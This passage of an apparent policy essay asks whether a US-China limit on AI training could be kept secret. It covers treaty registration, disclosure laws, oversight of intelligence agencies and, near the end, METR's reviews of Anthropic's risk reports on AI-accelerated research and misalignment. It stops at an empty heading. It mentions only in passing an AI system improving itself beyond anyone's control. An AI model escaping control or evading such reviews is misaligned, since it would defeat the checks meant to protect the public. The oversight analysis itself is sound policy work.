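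### What could stay hidden, and for how long

The periods in this table are rough judgements, and a single careless official could shorten any of them.

| Fact | How long it could stay hidden | What would probably reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| What negotiators offer each other | Months or years | A leak, or a dispute over the final text |
| A delay to one company's training run | One to three months | A late release or staff moving to other work |
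| A slowdown at all the leading companies | Six months to a year | No stronger models from anyone |
| An agreement that binds listed companies | About three months | The next quarterly report, unless the companies mislead investors |
| The shutdown of one military computing cluster | Years | A leak from a small group, or foreign intelligence |

The military cluster is the only entry where it looks feasible to keep a deep secret for long. The state owns the machines, so it has no investors to inform and no competitors to conspire with. If about 50 people knew the real reason for the shutdown, even Grimes's highest rate would give only a 6 per cent chance of a leak within five years. The other government would still need a way to check that the cluster had stopped.

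For private companies, three months of secrecy might be enough to prepare an immediate halt before developers could rush to start new runs, but it would not be enough to carry out a slowdown lasting years. Governments that wanted such a slowdown would have to admit it existed, though they could still keep inspection dates and the layout of data centres secret.

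## What law and democratic consent require to be public

A leak, a share filing or a lack of new models would probably expose a secret slowdown at private companies within a year. But governments are supposed to publish their agreements themselves, rather than leave them to be discovered. The international rule against secret treaties dates from the end of the First World War, and many countries also have their own laws about what legislators and the public must see. These rules still allow a lot of secrecy.

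### The treaties in the tsar's files

In November 1917, the Bolsheviks took over the Russian foreign ministry and began publishing the secret treaties they found there. In one, signed in London in 1915, the Allies had promised Italy parts of Austria-Hungary for joining the war. In another, Britain and France had divided up the Ottoman Empire's Arab lands. Allied soldiers had been fighting for these bargains without knowing about them.

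Wilson called for open covenants less than two months later, and in 1919 he helped write the idea into the Covenant, the founding treaty of the League of Nations. Donaldson (2017), in *The Survival of the Secret Treaty*, traces how Article 18 of the Covenant developed. David Hunter Miller, an American legal adviser, proposed that members publish their treaties. Robert Lansing, the secretary of state, added that members should register them with the League's staff, and Wilson added that no treaty would be binding until its parties had registered it.

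The penalty was harsh, because a state that hid a treaty could not legally hold its partner to it. France and Belgium found a way around it within months. In September 1920 they concluded a secret military accord, exchanged letters approving it, and registered only the letters. The League's secretary-general, Eric Drummond, decided that his staff would have to accept the two governments' assurance that the accord did not conflict with the Covenant.

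In 1921, a committee of lawyers suggested a milder penalty for failing to register a treaty. Under its proposal, states could still make binding treaties in secret, but they could not rely on them before the League's council, assembly or court. Supporters of Wilson's stricter version postponed the change, but the court never enforced that version and decided at least two cases under unregistered treaties.

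Governments had many motives for secrecy. Donaldson lists protecting a military or commercial advantage, steadying currencies, avoiding opposition at home and hiding one state's subordination to another. Some officials also came to think that secrecy could help keep the peace. In August 1939, Britain published a promise to defend Poland against any "European power", while a secret protocol specified that this meant Germany, as almost everyone had guessed. In the same month, Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to divide Poland between them.

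### Article 102 and its weak penalty

Article 102 of the UN Charter, signed in 1945, requires members to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN "as soon as possible" and requires the UN to publish them. A party to an unregistered treaty may not invoke it before any UN body, including the International Court of Justice. This penalty is close to the one that lawyers for the League of Nations suggested in 1921.

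A treaty remains valid even if it isn't registered with the UN, as the International Court of Justice held in 1994 in a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain. Azaria's *Secret Treaties in International Law and the Faith of States* explains that a state can still respond to a breach of a secret treaty by suspending one of its own obligations, without revealing either obligation to outsiders. The state can also go to a tribunal outside the UN, though this might make the treaty public.

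Article 102 of the UN Charter would put little pressure on the United States and China to register an agreement. Neither accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and each can veto any Security Council resolution to enforce an agreement against it. They would therefore lose almost nothing by being unable to invoke an unregistered agreement before the UN.

Donaldson estimates very roughly that states register about half of their treaties. She thinks foreign ministries often lack the staff to do better. Some omissions are deliberate, though. In December 1966 Britain and the United States signed an agreement, later registered with the UN, that let American forces use the island of Diego Garcia. In a secret exchange of notes, the United States also agreed to waive about $14 million that Britain owed for Polaris missiles. Congress did not learn of the waiver until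 the 1970s.

### Agreements that are not treaties

Article 102 applies only to agreements that create obligations under international law, so governments can avoid it by making a non-binding political promise instead. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states made promises about borders, human rights and military exercises, and stated that the text was not eligible for registration. They published it anyway, because its authority depended on people knowing about it.

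A document called a memorandum can still be legally binding. In 2017, as Azaria recounts, the International Court of Justice treated a memorandum between Somalia and Kenya as a treaty, mainly because of its terms. The United States and Britain have disagreed about whether some of their defence arrangements with each other are binding. American and Chinese presidents could likewise leave it unclear whether an AI memorandum is binding, and each could then describe it differently at home.

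Hollis (2026) notes in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* that a government can usually end a non-binding promise immediately without legal consequences. Neither law nor public opinion would therefore hold the parties to a secret, non-binding limit on AI, so they would have to rely on each other's continued self-interest.

### What Congress and the American public must see

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Presidents make most international agreements as executive agreements instead, based on a statute, an earlier treaty or their own constitutional powers. A Senate subcommittee set up in 1969 found that the executive had concluded several military agreements without telling Congress. In response, Congress passed the Case–Zablocki Act in August 1972, which required the State Department to send it the text of every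 executive agreement within 60 days of the agreement taking effect. That same summer, Kissinger and Dobrynin were secretly clarifying the limits on Soviet submarine missiles.

In *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020) found "systematic and consistent underreporting to Congress", and hundreds of agreements never reached Congress, as Anderson (2026) recounts in *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements*. The State Department also often gave vague or perfunctory legal justifications for the agreements it did report. In a summary of their article, they described a recent deal with Sudan that the public could not yet read, although it reportedly committed the United States to pass legislation.

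Congress tightened the law in 2022, effective September 2023. The new version, in the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, requires the State Department to send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees a monthly report containing each agreement signed in the previous month and the president's legal authority for it. The department must report again when an agreement takes effect and publish the text on its website within 120 days of that date. Side letters made in conjunction with an agreement count as part of the text, so a modern version of the SALT I clarification should reach Congress too.

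The law now covers non-binding agreements if they could significantly affect foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of either committee asks about them in writing. In April 2025, a senior senator used this power to request the text of the administration's arrangement with El Salvador to detain people deported from the United States. The secretary of state sent it the following month.

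The exceptions matter a great deal for AI. The State Department does not have to publish agreements that contain classified information, though it must still send them to Congress in a classified annex. Non-binding agreements made under defence or intelligence powers do not even have to be sent to Congress. A promise between the Pentagon and the Chinese military about AI in weapons could be one of these. Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* reports that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to a lawsuit by the three scholars.

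The law also leaves a gap for spoken promises. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), it explicitly requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but doesn't seem to require this for non-binding ones. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen may well be a non-binding oral agreement. If nobody wrote it down, there would be no text to give a senator who asked for it.

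The time limits are also generous. Suppose a binding US–China training limit took effect on the day both sides signed it, 1 March 2027. Congress would have to receive the text by the end of April, and the State Department could wait until 29 June, 120 days later, to publish it. The MIRI draft also gives states 120 days to find and register their chip clusters, so the two governments could finish registering them before American law required anyone to publish the agreement.

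### Missed deadlines

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, checked the first eighteen months under the new law. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) found that the State Department had reported 311 agreements, 90 of them late. GAO estimated from a sample that the department had published 86 per cent of the agreements it was required to publish, but only 53 per cent on time, and 38 per cent on time for binding agreements. Officials blamed slow paperwork from other agencies, translation problems and administrative errors. They also couldn't be sure that the list was complete, because the department did not ask agencies to confirm that they had submitted everything.

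The State Department's record of publishing agreements became much worse in 2025. When Lawfare, a legal publication where Anderson is an editor, sued the department in March 2026, the department had not posted the text of any binding agreement that had taken effect since June 2025. On 31 August, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. By late September, the department had at least published its legal justifications for agreements up to July 2026.

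Most of these delays look like neglect rather than concealment, but routine delays also make it easier to hide something. If half of all agreements are published late, a late one about AI is unlikely to raise suspicion.

The penalties are weak here too. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an agreement remains valid even if officials break the reporting rules. The Cato Institute proposes automatically cutting off funding for any agreement that reaches Congress late, or preventing some agreements from taking effect until Congress has had them for a fixed period. Either would give officials a stronger reason to report on time. But Cato also points out that notifying Congress of an agreement does not amount to getting its consent.

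### Britain and China

Britain's rules began with a promise rather than a statute in 1924, when the junior foreign minister Arthur Ponsonby told Parliament that the government would show it treaties for 21 days before ratifying them. He also wanted to tell Parliament about unsigned understandings that bound the country, but later governments largely forgot that part.

A 2010 law made the main promise binding, so the government must now publish a treaty and wait 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can delay ratification repeatedly by voting against it. Ministers can skip the wait in exceptional cases if they publish the treaty as soon as possible after ratifying it. The law doesn't cover non-binding memorandums, which British governments like to use for defence. However, a treaty can't change British law by itself, so a binding limit on a London developer such as Google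 DeepMind would normally need legislation debated in Parliament, unless an existing law gave ministers the power to impose it.

Under a 1990 Chinese law on treaty procedure, the Standing Committee of the national legislature ratifies the most important treaties, including those that conflict with existing Chinese law, and publishes them in its gazette. The cabinet, called the State Council, can approve many others itself. The Standing Committee's chairman belongs to the small group that runs the Communist Party, so ratification shows that the leadership agrees with a treaty, not that anyone has scrutinized it.

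| Rule | What it covers | When the text should appear | Main way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 102 | Binding agreements | As soon as possible | Make the agreement non-binding |
| US reporting law | Binding agreements and important non-binding ones | Monthly to Congress, within 120 days to the public | Classify it, or make a non-binding agreement under defence or intelligence powers |
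| British law of 2010 | Treaties that need ratification | At least 21 sitting days before ratification | Use a memorandum, or claim exceptional circumstances |
| Chinese law of 1990 | Mainly treaties the Standing Committee ratifies | After ratification | Leave approval to the State Council |

Beijing could also enforce an unpublished limit more easily than Washington could. Chinese regulators often give companies private instructions, known in the industry as "window guidance". In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. American negotiators would therefore learn little about China's compliance from its published law, and Chinese negotiators might wonder why the US government could not give companies private instructions too.

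### Why companies need published rules

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagines a king called Rex who writes a legal code, keeps it secret and uses it to decide his subjects' disputes. The subjects object that they cannot know the rules. Fuller concludes that Rex has failed to make law at all, rather than made bad law, because people can only follow rules they can find out about.

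American law reflects this idea. A federal agency generally can't enforce a rule it should have published but didn't, except against someone who actually knew about it. Similarly, an earlier version of the U.S. Code let the State Department leave some international agreements unpublished if they created no rights or duties for private people. A training limit would create such duties for every developer.

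The president also needs legal authority to give companies orders. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution. A secret promise to China would not give a president that authority over AI companies.

The exception for people who know about a rule suggests that officials could use an existing statute to give the same confidential order to each of the six or so leading developers. That might work for a short halt. During a longer one, a new company could buy enough chips to exceed a limit it had never heard of, and any company challenging the order would have to do so in closed court.

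Governments have also published laws but kept their interpretations of them secret. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let investigators demand business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 a secret court accepted that this covered the phone records of nearly everyone in the United States. The public found out in 2013, when Snowden leaked one of the court's orders. Two years later, a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the programme.

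Congress could make the same mistake with AI by banning "unacceptably dangerous" training runs and leaving officials to define the term in a classified document. Developers might know the limit was 10²⁴ FLOP, but voters could read the whole law and still not know whether it banned most training runs or hardly any. This could be worse than having no published law, because people would wrongly think they knew what their representatives had passed.

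### Could officials admit to it?

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if admitting to it would defeat its purpose by making everyone resist. He warned that passing this test does not make a policy just, since a ruler who is strong enough can announce an unjust policy and carry it out anyway. The essay's second edition also contained a joking "secret article" saying that governments should take advice from philosophers, which Kant thought they would be too embarrassed to do openly.

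A permanently hidden training limit fails Kant's publicity test. Developers can comply with a published limit, so the main reason to hide it would be to avoid objections from them or from voters. A surprise halt is different because announcing its date in advance would cause a rush to start new runs. The government could still announce that it might order a halt without warning. Drivers accept unmarked police cars on much the same basis.

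Whether a policy passes Kant's publicity test depends on how it is described. "We will stop your training run on Tuesday" fails and "we may stop training runs without notice" passes, although both could describe the same halt. Kant does not say how general the description should be, so officials could get almost any secret policy through the test by describing it vaguely enough.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a democracy may keep a policy secret if citizens and their representatives have had a chance to debate and approve the decision to keep it secret. In his view, officials have to seek that approval rather than assume people would give it if asked.

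By this standard, Congress could pass a public law allowing the president to keep an agreed training limit confidential for 90 days, and voters could judge whether that was too long. A law that let the president hide "any information about AI safety" would not give voters enough information to judge it. Public debate over the law would warn developers that a halt was possible, but the July 2026 letter had already warned them.

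### Who checks that officials follow the rule?

Approving a rule for secrecy does not ensure that officials follow it. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political scientist Rahul Sagar finds problems with each group that might check. Judges usually lack the knowledge to overrule officials on national security. Legislators oversee secrets in private, so voters can't tell how well they do it. Leakers choose what to reveal and may have political motives. Sagar concludes that democracies must still tolerate some leaks because no other check on the executive is as credible.

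Suppose the president kept a training limit confidential under Thompson's kind of law and quietly exempted a political ally's company. A judge might accept that the exemption served national security, and legislators who knew about it could not tell voters. An engineer at a rival company might leak the exemption, but would want the ally to lose its advantage and might leave out the reasons for it.

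Unlike most of Sagar's other cases, an AI agreement would have a rival government as an overseer. China would have a strong reason to watch for an American company training a forbidden model. But it might prefer to stay silent in exchange for an exemption of its own, and American voters would then learn of neither the violation nor the exemption.

Sagar's argument is a good reason to keep few secrets, but it does not show that supervising them is useless. An official who has to justify an exemption to a judge and a committee takes a bigger risk than one who has to justify it to nobody, even if both reviewers are usually too trusting.

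In *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements*, Deeks (2017) is more comfortable with secrecy between states. She found that most of the secret commitments that have come to light were consistent with the UN Charter, and that some advanced its purposes. In July 2017, for example, the United States and Russia secretly agreed to bar Iranian-backed fighters from parts of Syria. Deeks also cites secret agreements from 2013 and 2014 in which Qatar promised its Gulf neighbours to limit its support for hostile groups. These broke down in June 2017, when Qatar's neighbours cut ties with it and accused it of breaking its promises. The texts appeared in the press the following month.

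Deeks's evidence has the same weakness as the evidence on secret promises in arms control, since the worst agreements may be the ones nobody has found. It also concerns a different question from Thompson's, because two governments could obey the UN Charter while hiding from their own citizens a law those citizens had to follow. Deeks recognises this democratic problem and proposes procedural safeguards. Her defence would fit a secret promise to shut down one military computing cluster much better than a hidden limit on private companies.

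### Do people accept decisions more readily when they can watch?

Openness might also have a practical benefit for governments if people are more willing to accept decisions they have watched officials make. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy* using invented accounts of representatives making decisions in schools. They varied how much readers learned about the process and asked how acceptable they found it.

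Openness could increase acceptance, but people did not need to see everything. In a 2011 version of the study, De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues reported that representatives who decided behind closed doors could gain much of the benefit by carefully explaining their reasons afterwards. Full openness did better only when it showed respectful, rational argument. Treaty negotiations that trade chip exports for inspections would probably not meet that condition.

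Drawing on another experiment, with more than 1,000 participants, de Fine Licht (2014) argued in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* that openness helps less when a decision involves trade-offs over human life or well-being. People may dislike watching officials weigh lives against money, even when somebody has to. Officials deciding how much risk of a disastrous AI accident to accept would face this kind of trade-off.

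A German survey experiment found a clearer drawback to secrecy. Negotiators for the European Union had provoked protests by keeping much of their trade talks with the United States and Canada confidential. In the experiment, reported in *Wheeling and Dealing Behind Closed Doors*, researchers randomly varied what members of a representative panel read about the openness of a negotiation. People supported a policy less if they believed its negotiators had worked in secret.

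These results conflict less than they seem to, because the school experiments compared closed decisions with and without a good explanation, while the German one measured the effect of secrecy itself. Together they suggest that governments would probably lose some support by negotiating an AI limit in private, but could regain part of it by explaining their choices in detail when they publish. The White House explained little in its brief account of the September 2026 talks with China.

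All these participants knew there had been a decision. None of the experiments measured how people react when they discover they have been living under a rule nobody told them about. I expect that discovery to do more damage than a closed meeting.

### The emergency argument

Supporters of a secret limit could reply that this process takes too long, while a secret promise could take effect the same night. If an AI system were close to improving itself beyond anyone's control, a company might train the dangerous model while the president waited for Congress to debate a limit. Supporters could add that opponents might defeat a necessary agreement for bad reasons.

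The risk that developers will rush to beat a deadline is a strong argument for acting quickly, but a weaker one for continuing to hide what the government has done. After the first few weeks, developers have stopped and can no longer rush. Britain's treaty law similarly lets ministers ratify a treaty first in an emergency and publish it soon afterwards.

The longer an agreement stays secret, the more likely it is to pass to a new president, who may not hear about it if it was never written down. In 2009, the Obama administration demanded that Israel stop all building in its West Bank settlements. Israeli officials replied that President George W. Bush's aides had privately agreed that some building could continue. The secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, said the new administration had found no record of such an agreement and did not consider itself bound by it. Elliott Abrams, one of the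 aides involved, insisted that the agreement had existed.

This did Clinton little political harm, because American voters had never supported the promise or known about it. A president who inherited a secret training limit could disown it just as easily, especially if AI companies had donated to the president's campaign. Chinese leaders could foresee this and might expect the whole agreement to last only until the next American election.

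A president can withdraw the United States from an agreement even if it is public. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. President Trump also withdrew in 2019 from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the Senate had approved. But if Congress wrote a limit on AI training into law, the limit would bind American companies until Congress repealed it, even if a president left the agreement. A president could neglect to enforce the limit, but would then have to explain why to people who could read the law.

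This example uses invented numbers to compare three ways to start a five-year limit. Suppose a secret limit would last a year before somebody exposed it, and would then have a 30 per cent chance of surviving the scandal and any change of president. Suppose also that Congress would take six months to consider a public limit and would have a 50 per cent chance of passing it. The example assumes that a limit that survives or passes lasts for the rest of the five years.

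| Approach | Calculation | Expected years of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Secret limit | 1 + 0.3 × 4 | 2.2 |
| Public limit after a vote | 0.5 × 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Immediate public halt, then a vote | 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.5 | 2.75 |

Secrecy would do better than an immediate public halt only if the secret limit had more than about a 44 per cent chance of staying in force after being exposed. Secrecy would also look better if Congress were very unlikely to approve anything, but that is an uncomfortable argument for a democratic government to make. If the danger were so great that the first six months mattered more than all the time after, the secret limit and the public halt would be equally good, since both would start immediately.

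The public halt needs a law that already allows it. Before any emergency, Congress could pass a law that lets the president stop the largest training runs for, say, 90 days and requires a vote to continue. It would have to write the limits carefully, because a president who wanted to extend the halt could try to avoid the vote by calling it a safety review. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets a similar limit, giving presidents 60 days to use force without approval from Congress, with up to 30 more to withdraw. In 2011, President Barack Obama continued the bombing of Libya past the deadline by arguing that it did not amount to "hostilities".

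## Legislators and reviewers cleared to see secrets

If Congress let a president keep a training limit confidential for 90 days, voters would need someone else to check what the president did in the meantime. A cleared overseer is a legislator, judge or outside reviewer who may see secret material to check the people who hold it. American and British legislators have overseen spies this way for decades, with mixed results. In 2026, an AI company tried something similar with reviewers from a nonprofit.

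### Who learns of a secret, and when

The US Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, after investigators revealed that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders and opened Americans' letters. The House followed in 1977. The law now requires intelligence agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed".

Stricter rules apply to covert action, meaning operations to influence events abroad in which the United States hides its role. The president must approve each operation in a written order, called a finding, and normally has to report the finding to the intelligence committees before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only the Gang of Eight, made up of the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. A president who tells nobody beforehand must inform the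 committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

Congress tightened these rules after the Iran–Contra affair. In January 1986, President Ronald Reagan secretly approved arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. Congress found out ten months later, only because a Lebanese magazine had published the story. Since 2010, a president who briefs only the eight has also had to give the other committee members a general description of the finding, so the operation is no longer a deep secret to them.

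None of these overseers can veto an operation. They can object in private, which sometimes works. In 2004, George W. Bush's administration reportedly dropped a covert plan to help candidates in Iraq's election after Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House, protested. The committees can also try to cut off an operation's funding. If the Senate committee votes to publish a secret, the president has five days to object, and the full Senate can then decide. The House has a similar procedure, but neither chamber is known to have used its procedure to publish anything over a president's objection.

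Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee dates from 1994, and a 2013 law gave it stronger powers. The prime minister can remove sensitive passages from its reports and influences when they appear. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, and the public first saw it in July 2020, after a general election.

| | US intelligence committees | Gang of Eight | British committee |
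|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 40 legislators, whom party leaders mostly choose | Eight congressional leaders | Nine legislators, whom the prime minister nominates and Parliament appoints |
| Staff | Dozens, with security clearances | Usually none in the briefing | A small office |
| Documents | Wide access, with power to subpoena | Whatever the briefers bring | Can demand them, but ministers may refuse, and current operations are mostly off limits |
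| Power to block | Only through budgets and laws | None as a group | None |
| Power to publish | A committee vote, then the full chamber if the president objects | None as a group | After the prime minister has removed sensitive material |

### Senators at the arms talks

By 1985, the United States had signed three nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union that the Senate had never approved. The Senate's party leaders, Robert Dole and Robert Byrd, wanted senators to follow the next negotiations from the start. In January they created the Arms Control Observer Group, about a dozen senators from both parties, who travelled to Geneva when new talks opened in March.

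American negotiators briefed the Senate observers on confidential proposals. The observers also talked informally with the Soviet delegation, but they did not negotiate or sit in the formal sessions. If a term would fail in the Senate, they could warn the negotiators while there was still time to change it. They could also tell other senators that they had followed a compromise from the beginning and thought it sound. President Wilson had taken no senators to Paris in 1919, and the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles.

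In May 1988, the Senate approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. The observers probably helped, but a treaty signed by a president as hostile to the Soviet Union as Reagan would have been popular without them. Observers can lose some of their independence, because a senator who has spent two years advising on a text may be slow to find fault with it. They also depend on their hosts for information. If senators had joined Gerard Smith's delegation in 1971, they would have known no more about Kissinger's back channel than Smith did.

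### Nunn reads the negotiating record

The 1972 treaty on missile defences banned developing and testing defences based in space. Reagan wanted a defence that might use lasers in space. In October 1985, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such weapons, provided it did not deploy them. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, argued that the secret negotiating record supported this. In his reading, Soviet negotiators had never agreed to ban tests of weapons that used new physical principles.

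In 1972, however, officials had described the stricter ban to the Senate. The dispute was partly about whether the president could set that description aside because of papers senators had never seen. Sofaer thought the United States owed the Soviet Union only what the two governments had agreed. Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, replied that the Senate had consented to the treaty as officials had explained it. If a later president could replace that explanation with a secret one, senators would never know what they were approving.

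After senators demanded the negotiating record, the administration let them read it under guard. Nunn, who also helped lead the observer group, became chairman of the Armed Services Committee in January 1987. In March he gave speeches on three successive days, covering what officials had told the Senate in 1972, how the two governments had behaved since, and what the record contained. He found the record somewhat ambiguous but concluded that the strict reading was correct. He made these findings public without publishing the secret cables. Smith, who had led the American delegation, also rejected the new reading.

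Congress then used the defence budget to keep missile-defence tests within the strict reading of the 1972 treaty. When the Senate approved the missile treaty in 1988, it required the United States to interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it at the time. The Clinton administration formally returned to the strict reading of the 1972 treaty in 1993.

Nunn had advantages that overseers of spies often lack. He could read original documents over several months with help from expert staff, and his committee wrote the annual defence bill. The treaty was public, so everyone knew what was in dispute, and he could announce his conclusion without endangering a source.

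A similar dispute could easily arise over AI. Suppose officials told Congress that a limit on training runs also covered further training of existing models, and a later president said that the secret record showed otherwise. Senators could answer that claim only if the agreement, or the law approving it, gave them access to the record.

### Surveillance and rendition after 2001

In October 2001, President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders that the law normally required. Officials first briefed the senior members of the intelligence committees three weeks later. Most other members knew nothing about the programme until *The New York Times* revealed it in December 2005. The Congressional Research Service later doubted that such narrow briefings had been lawful, because the exception that lets officials brief only a small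 group covers covert action, and this programme was intelligence collection.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a briefing in July 2003. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand that day because he was not allowed to share the information even with a typist. "I am neither a technician nor an attorney," he wrote, adding that he could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or lawyers. He put a copy of the letter in a safe, and the programme continued.

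In March 2004, the Justice Department refused to certify that part of the programme was legal, and the White House called in the congressional leaders. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, testified in 2007 that the leaders had agreed the work should continue. Several Democrats who had been in the room denied it, and there was no shared record to settle the question.

The British committee failed in a different way when it investigated rendition, in which governments secretly move prisoners to other countries without going through the courts, sometimes to places where they face torture. In July 2007, it reported no evidence that British agencies had been complicit. But in 2004, the foreign intelligence service, MI6, had helped deliver Abdel Hakim Belhaj and his pregnant wife to Libya, whose leader, Muammar Gaddafi, he opposed. The public learned this in 2011, when researchers found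 MI6's letters in an abandoned office in Tripoli.

The committee investigated again with better access and reviewed about 40,000 documents. In June 2018, it reported 28 cases in which British agencies had suggested, planned or agreed to rendition operations, and three in which they had paid or offered to pay for them. In 232 cases, officers had continued to supply questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected that a prisoner was being mistreated. The prime minister, Theresa May, still would not let the committee question many of the officers it wanted to hear from, and the committee ended its inquiry early.

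The 2007 members were not necessarily careless, since they could only ask the agencies for information and the agencies had not given them everything. In 2008, judges hearing a case brought by Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo prisoner, learned of relevant documents that the committee had never seen.

### How to make oversight stronger

By the time officials briefed Senator Rockefeller, the NSA had been intercepting messages for almost two years, and stopping would have meant admitting a mistake. An AI law could require officials to notify overseers before any exemption from a training limit takes effect, or within two days in an emergency. It could also require both sides to sign minutes of each briefing, which would have prevented the argument about what was said at the March 2004 briefing.

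Few legislators could judge on their own whether a new training method had made a compute limit meaningless. If each of eight overseers could bring one cleared lawyer and one cleared engineer, 24 people would know the secret instead of eight. That is a drawback, but a small one compared with the thousands of people who might work on a training limit.

Legislative investigators can depend on the agency they are investigating for access to its files. When Senate staff investigated the CIA's interrogations of terrorism suspects, they had to read the files on computers that the CIA provided. In 2010, CIA personnel removed about 900 documents from the system, and in 2014 the agency's inspector general found that employees had improperly searched the staff's side of it. The staff still wrote a report of more than 6,000 pages, and the committee published a long summary in December 2014.

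Overseers can depend less on officials by choosing which files to examine. Suppose officials had granted 40 exemptions from a training limit, four of them as political favours. An overseer who picked ten files at random would have about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. If the officials picked the ten files, they could leave out all four.

**Legislators have no accepted way to warn the public.** The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But a senator who did the same today could lose access to secrets or even be expelled, and would have to decide alone that the secret was safe to reveal. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government had interpreted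 its surveillance law. He could not describe the interpretation, and few people paid much attention until Snowden's leak two years later.

Overseers of an AI agreement could have the right to publish a short statement of disagreement without revealing the secret behind it. For example, three members might announce that they consider the government's public account of the training limit misleading. The president would then have a month to correct the account or defend it before the whole committee in closed session. Foreign intelligence agencies would learn that something was wrong, but not what. This would partly answer Sagar's doubts about overseers whom voters cannot judge, because voters would at least know that the overseers disagreed with the government.

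### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier AI models and reviews companies' claims about them. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR staff examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who did about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

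METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

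METR's experts were in a better position than Rockefeller. They saw internal records and could tell the public that something was missing. They could also compare the company's private and public statements, much as Nunn did with the treaty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what they found. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was only just below two, and Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

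The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses the speed of AI-assisted research as a warning sign. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Readers of the August report did not get this correction until 5 November. If Anthropic's research had doubled in speed, the company would have made about six months of progress at the old rate during those three months.

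In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. This criticism is some evidence against the worry that METR is too friendly with Anthropic to judge it fairly.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay responds to Amodei's promise in September to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, an arrangement he compared to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges objects that METR is too small, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

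The objection about authority is hard to answer. A bank supervisor has legal powers, and Nunn had influence over the defence budget. Anthropic, however, could decline METR's individual requests, and METR neither sought nor received permission to try the unreleased models. The terms also vary between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, although the company made no redactions. Even if reviewers are honest under such terms, outsiders would never read the reviews that a company chose to block.

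Overseers also become targets for spies. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either. A foreign government that could not break into an AI company might well target its reviewers instead.

### A committee asks for the missing pages

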